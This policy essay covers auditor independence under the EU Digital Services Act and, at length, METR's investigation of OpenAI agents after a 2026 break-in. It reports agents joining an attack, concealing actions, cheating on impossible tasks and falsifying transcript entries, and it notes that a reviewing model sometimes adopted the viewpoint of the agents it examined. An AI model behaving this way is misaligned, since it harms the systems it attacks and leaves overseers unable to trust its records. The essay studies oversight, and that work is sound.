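Article 37 bans conflicts of interest and fees that depend on the result. An auditor may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It may audit the same company under the Act for at most ten consecutive years. It must have proven expertise in risk management and technical competence. A further regulation sets out how the company verifies the auditor's abilities and independence, according to EU Reporter. The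 company therefore judges whether its own auditor is independent, as American chemical plants would under the 2024 rule.

The ban on other services covers only work related to the audited matters, so a firm could still audit the same company's accounts, which may be a much larger contract. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) raises the question of whether EY or PwC would hesitate to publish a negative report on Google's or Meta's recommender systems (the software that chooses what each user sees) if it also audited that company's finances. The same paper notes that a large firm can subcontract the technical work to small specialists while keeping control of the audit, and that the effect on independence is unclear.

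Article 37, as reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), requires the auditor's report to describe what the auditor examined, the methods used, the main findings and the outsiders consulted. The report must also give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The draft rules summarised in *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) require the auditor to have a reasonable level of assurance for any of the three. This disclosure lets outsiders compare reports, which they can't do with most AI assessments.

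### What reviewers found in the platform audits

The first 19 audit reports under the Digital Services Act (DSA) came out at the end of 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the audits, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). FTI Consulting audited X and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* reports that many of the teams from the three large firms audited companies their firm already had a relationship with.

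KPMG counts 18 of the 19 reports as negative, which is good evidence that an auditor will sometimes criticise a client that pays it. However, the 18 include qualified opinions, which in auditing usually mean that the client complied except in stated respects, so the count doesn't show how serious the failures were.

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (DSA Observatory, 2025) criticises auditors for leaving illegitimate gaps in their audits, being reluctant to interpret the law, and doing little meaningful assessment of systemic risks, especially those from recommender systems. Some of the benchmarks for compliance came from the platforms. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examines the reports on all 19 services and finds significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices.

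Perhaps the auditors were willing to fail a client on a clear duty but avoided the harder judgments. They may have lacked independence, since a client will object more to an auditor's opinion of its main product than to a finding that a form is missing. They may also have lacked standards and skills, because accountants have had little practice at judging whether software harms public debate. The reviews can't distinguish between these explanations, and both problems could arise in audits of AI developers.

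X changed its auditor after the first round of audits. A company may have ordinary reasons for doing this, such as price, but an outsider can't easily tell whether it was looking for a friendlier auditor. The rules could require a company to explain the change to the regulator and allow the departing auditor to give its own account.

The second round of audits covered 23 platforms and search engines, according to Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), who work at KPMG. They also report that the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first major fine under the Act. Fines this large give platforms a stronger reason to fix the problems auditors find, provided the Commission reads the audit reports.

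### METR's investigation at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research examine how its agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the engagement in unusual detail. That makes the investigation a useful case, although it was not a full audit because it didn't check OpenAI against a standard.

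| Term | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Period | OpenAI | June 26 to July 13, 2026 |
| Questions | METR and OpenAI | Seven, one of them at OpenAI's request |
| Time | OpenAI, by invitation | Two days planned, six in the end |
| Records | OpenAI, in response to METR's requests | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 of their messages and files |
| Publication | METR wrote the report; OpenAI could remove non-public information | A public report with some redactions |
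| Payment | METR's standard policy | No fee, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models |

The agreed questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they worked together or concealed their actions. OpenAI added a question about whether the test itself had contributed. According to METR, it had, because many of the tasks were impossible, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. That answer is useful, but it also moves some of the blame from the model to the test.

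The investigation's scope left out similar behaviour during training since May and a later breach of OpenAI's own systems. It also left out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned remedies would work. The investigators could therefore describe what the agents did, but not how OpenAI's training had led to it. Before the investigation, METR had argued that a full inquiry should trace the causes back to training and judge the remedies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepted that this might take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

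METR had no direct access to the data on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this set in its drafts, OpenAI invited the team back and provided a much larger one. METR then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random, tried to trace each to a transcript it had, and estimated that it had slightly more than 90 percent of the relevant activity on the agents' main message board. Any auditor that receives records from the company could use a similar check, but METR got the larger set only because OpenAI chose to provide it.

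The team also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and made unavailable to its own researchers too.

### Who could change the report

OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could publish the general scope and terms of the engagement, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states at the front of the public report that, apart from redactions the report points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This helps, because readers at least know that METR did not think the cuts were misleading.

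OpenAI also gave feedback beyond redactions, and METR changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Outsiders can't judge these changes without seeing the drafts.

In a footnote, METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with companies. Its staff knew that their handling of the case might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and this affected some drafting, editing and redaction decisions. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, and it published unflattering findings, including that about 700 agents joined the attack. But the footnote is direct evidence that METR, which took no fee, faced the pressure that Brundage and colleagues describe.

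OpenAI also published its own report on the incident. METR, the outside investigator, did not see this report before publication and did not check its claims.

### The free use of OpenAI's models

Although the free credits were not income for METR, they made it dependent on OpenAI to do its work. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so AI agents did most of the reading. OpenAI raised the limit on how fast the team could use the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). A less cooperative company could have left the limit unchanged.

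The free credits also affected the evidence. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, and about 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* notes both this overlap and the free credits. METR found no specific case of the model lying in its analysis but could not rule it out. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it did not clearly say that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive.

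METR also reports ordinary mistakes by its AI agents. One missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, and staff could check only parts of it. METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but nobody could have finished such an investigation in the time available without AI.

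The records were incomplete, and agents had falsified entries in more than 7 percent of the transcripts. METR found only small, obvious falsifications and could not rule out better-hidden ones. For all these reasons, it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

A different model would have reduced the conflict, but sending the transcripts to a competitor's service would have exposed OpenAI's secrets. Investigators could instead run a model with publicly available weights on OpenAI's premises, with a common fund paying for the computing. A weaker model might make more mistakes, so the investigators could run both models on a sample and read the cases where the results differed.

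### Terms that would protect the next investigator

METR calls the investigation an excellent precedent. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, accuses OpenAI of imposing extremely restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wants investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes, by law if necessary. Both views are reasonable. OpenAI had no duty to admit anyone, and it became more open as the work went on. But a company with more to hide could offer the same initial terms and never loosen them.

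Suppose Larkfield's coding model breaks into another company's systems. The regulator draws Oduya's name from a list of three qualified firms and sets the questions, including how training led to the behaviour. A common fund pays Oduya's fee and computing costs. Oduya can search the original records itself, and Larkfield has to preserve a copy of the model for Oduya to test.

Oduya sends its draft to Larkfield and the regulator on the same day. Larkfield can correct facts and mark secrets, but the regulator decides what to remove and keeps the full version. Oduya can ignore any objection Larkfield makes to the tone, and the regulator has a record of it. Another firm then repeats a random fifth of the factual checks.

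Oduya would have little reason to please Larkfield under these terms, because its next assignment would not depend on Larkfield's goodwill. Oduya would still need Larkfield's engineers to explain the records, and they might tell it less than OpenAI's researchers told METR.
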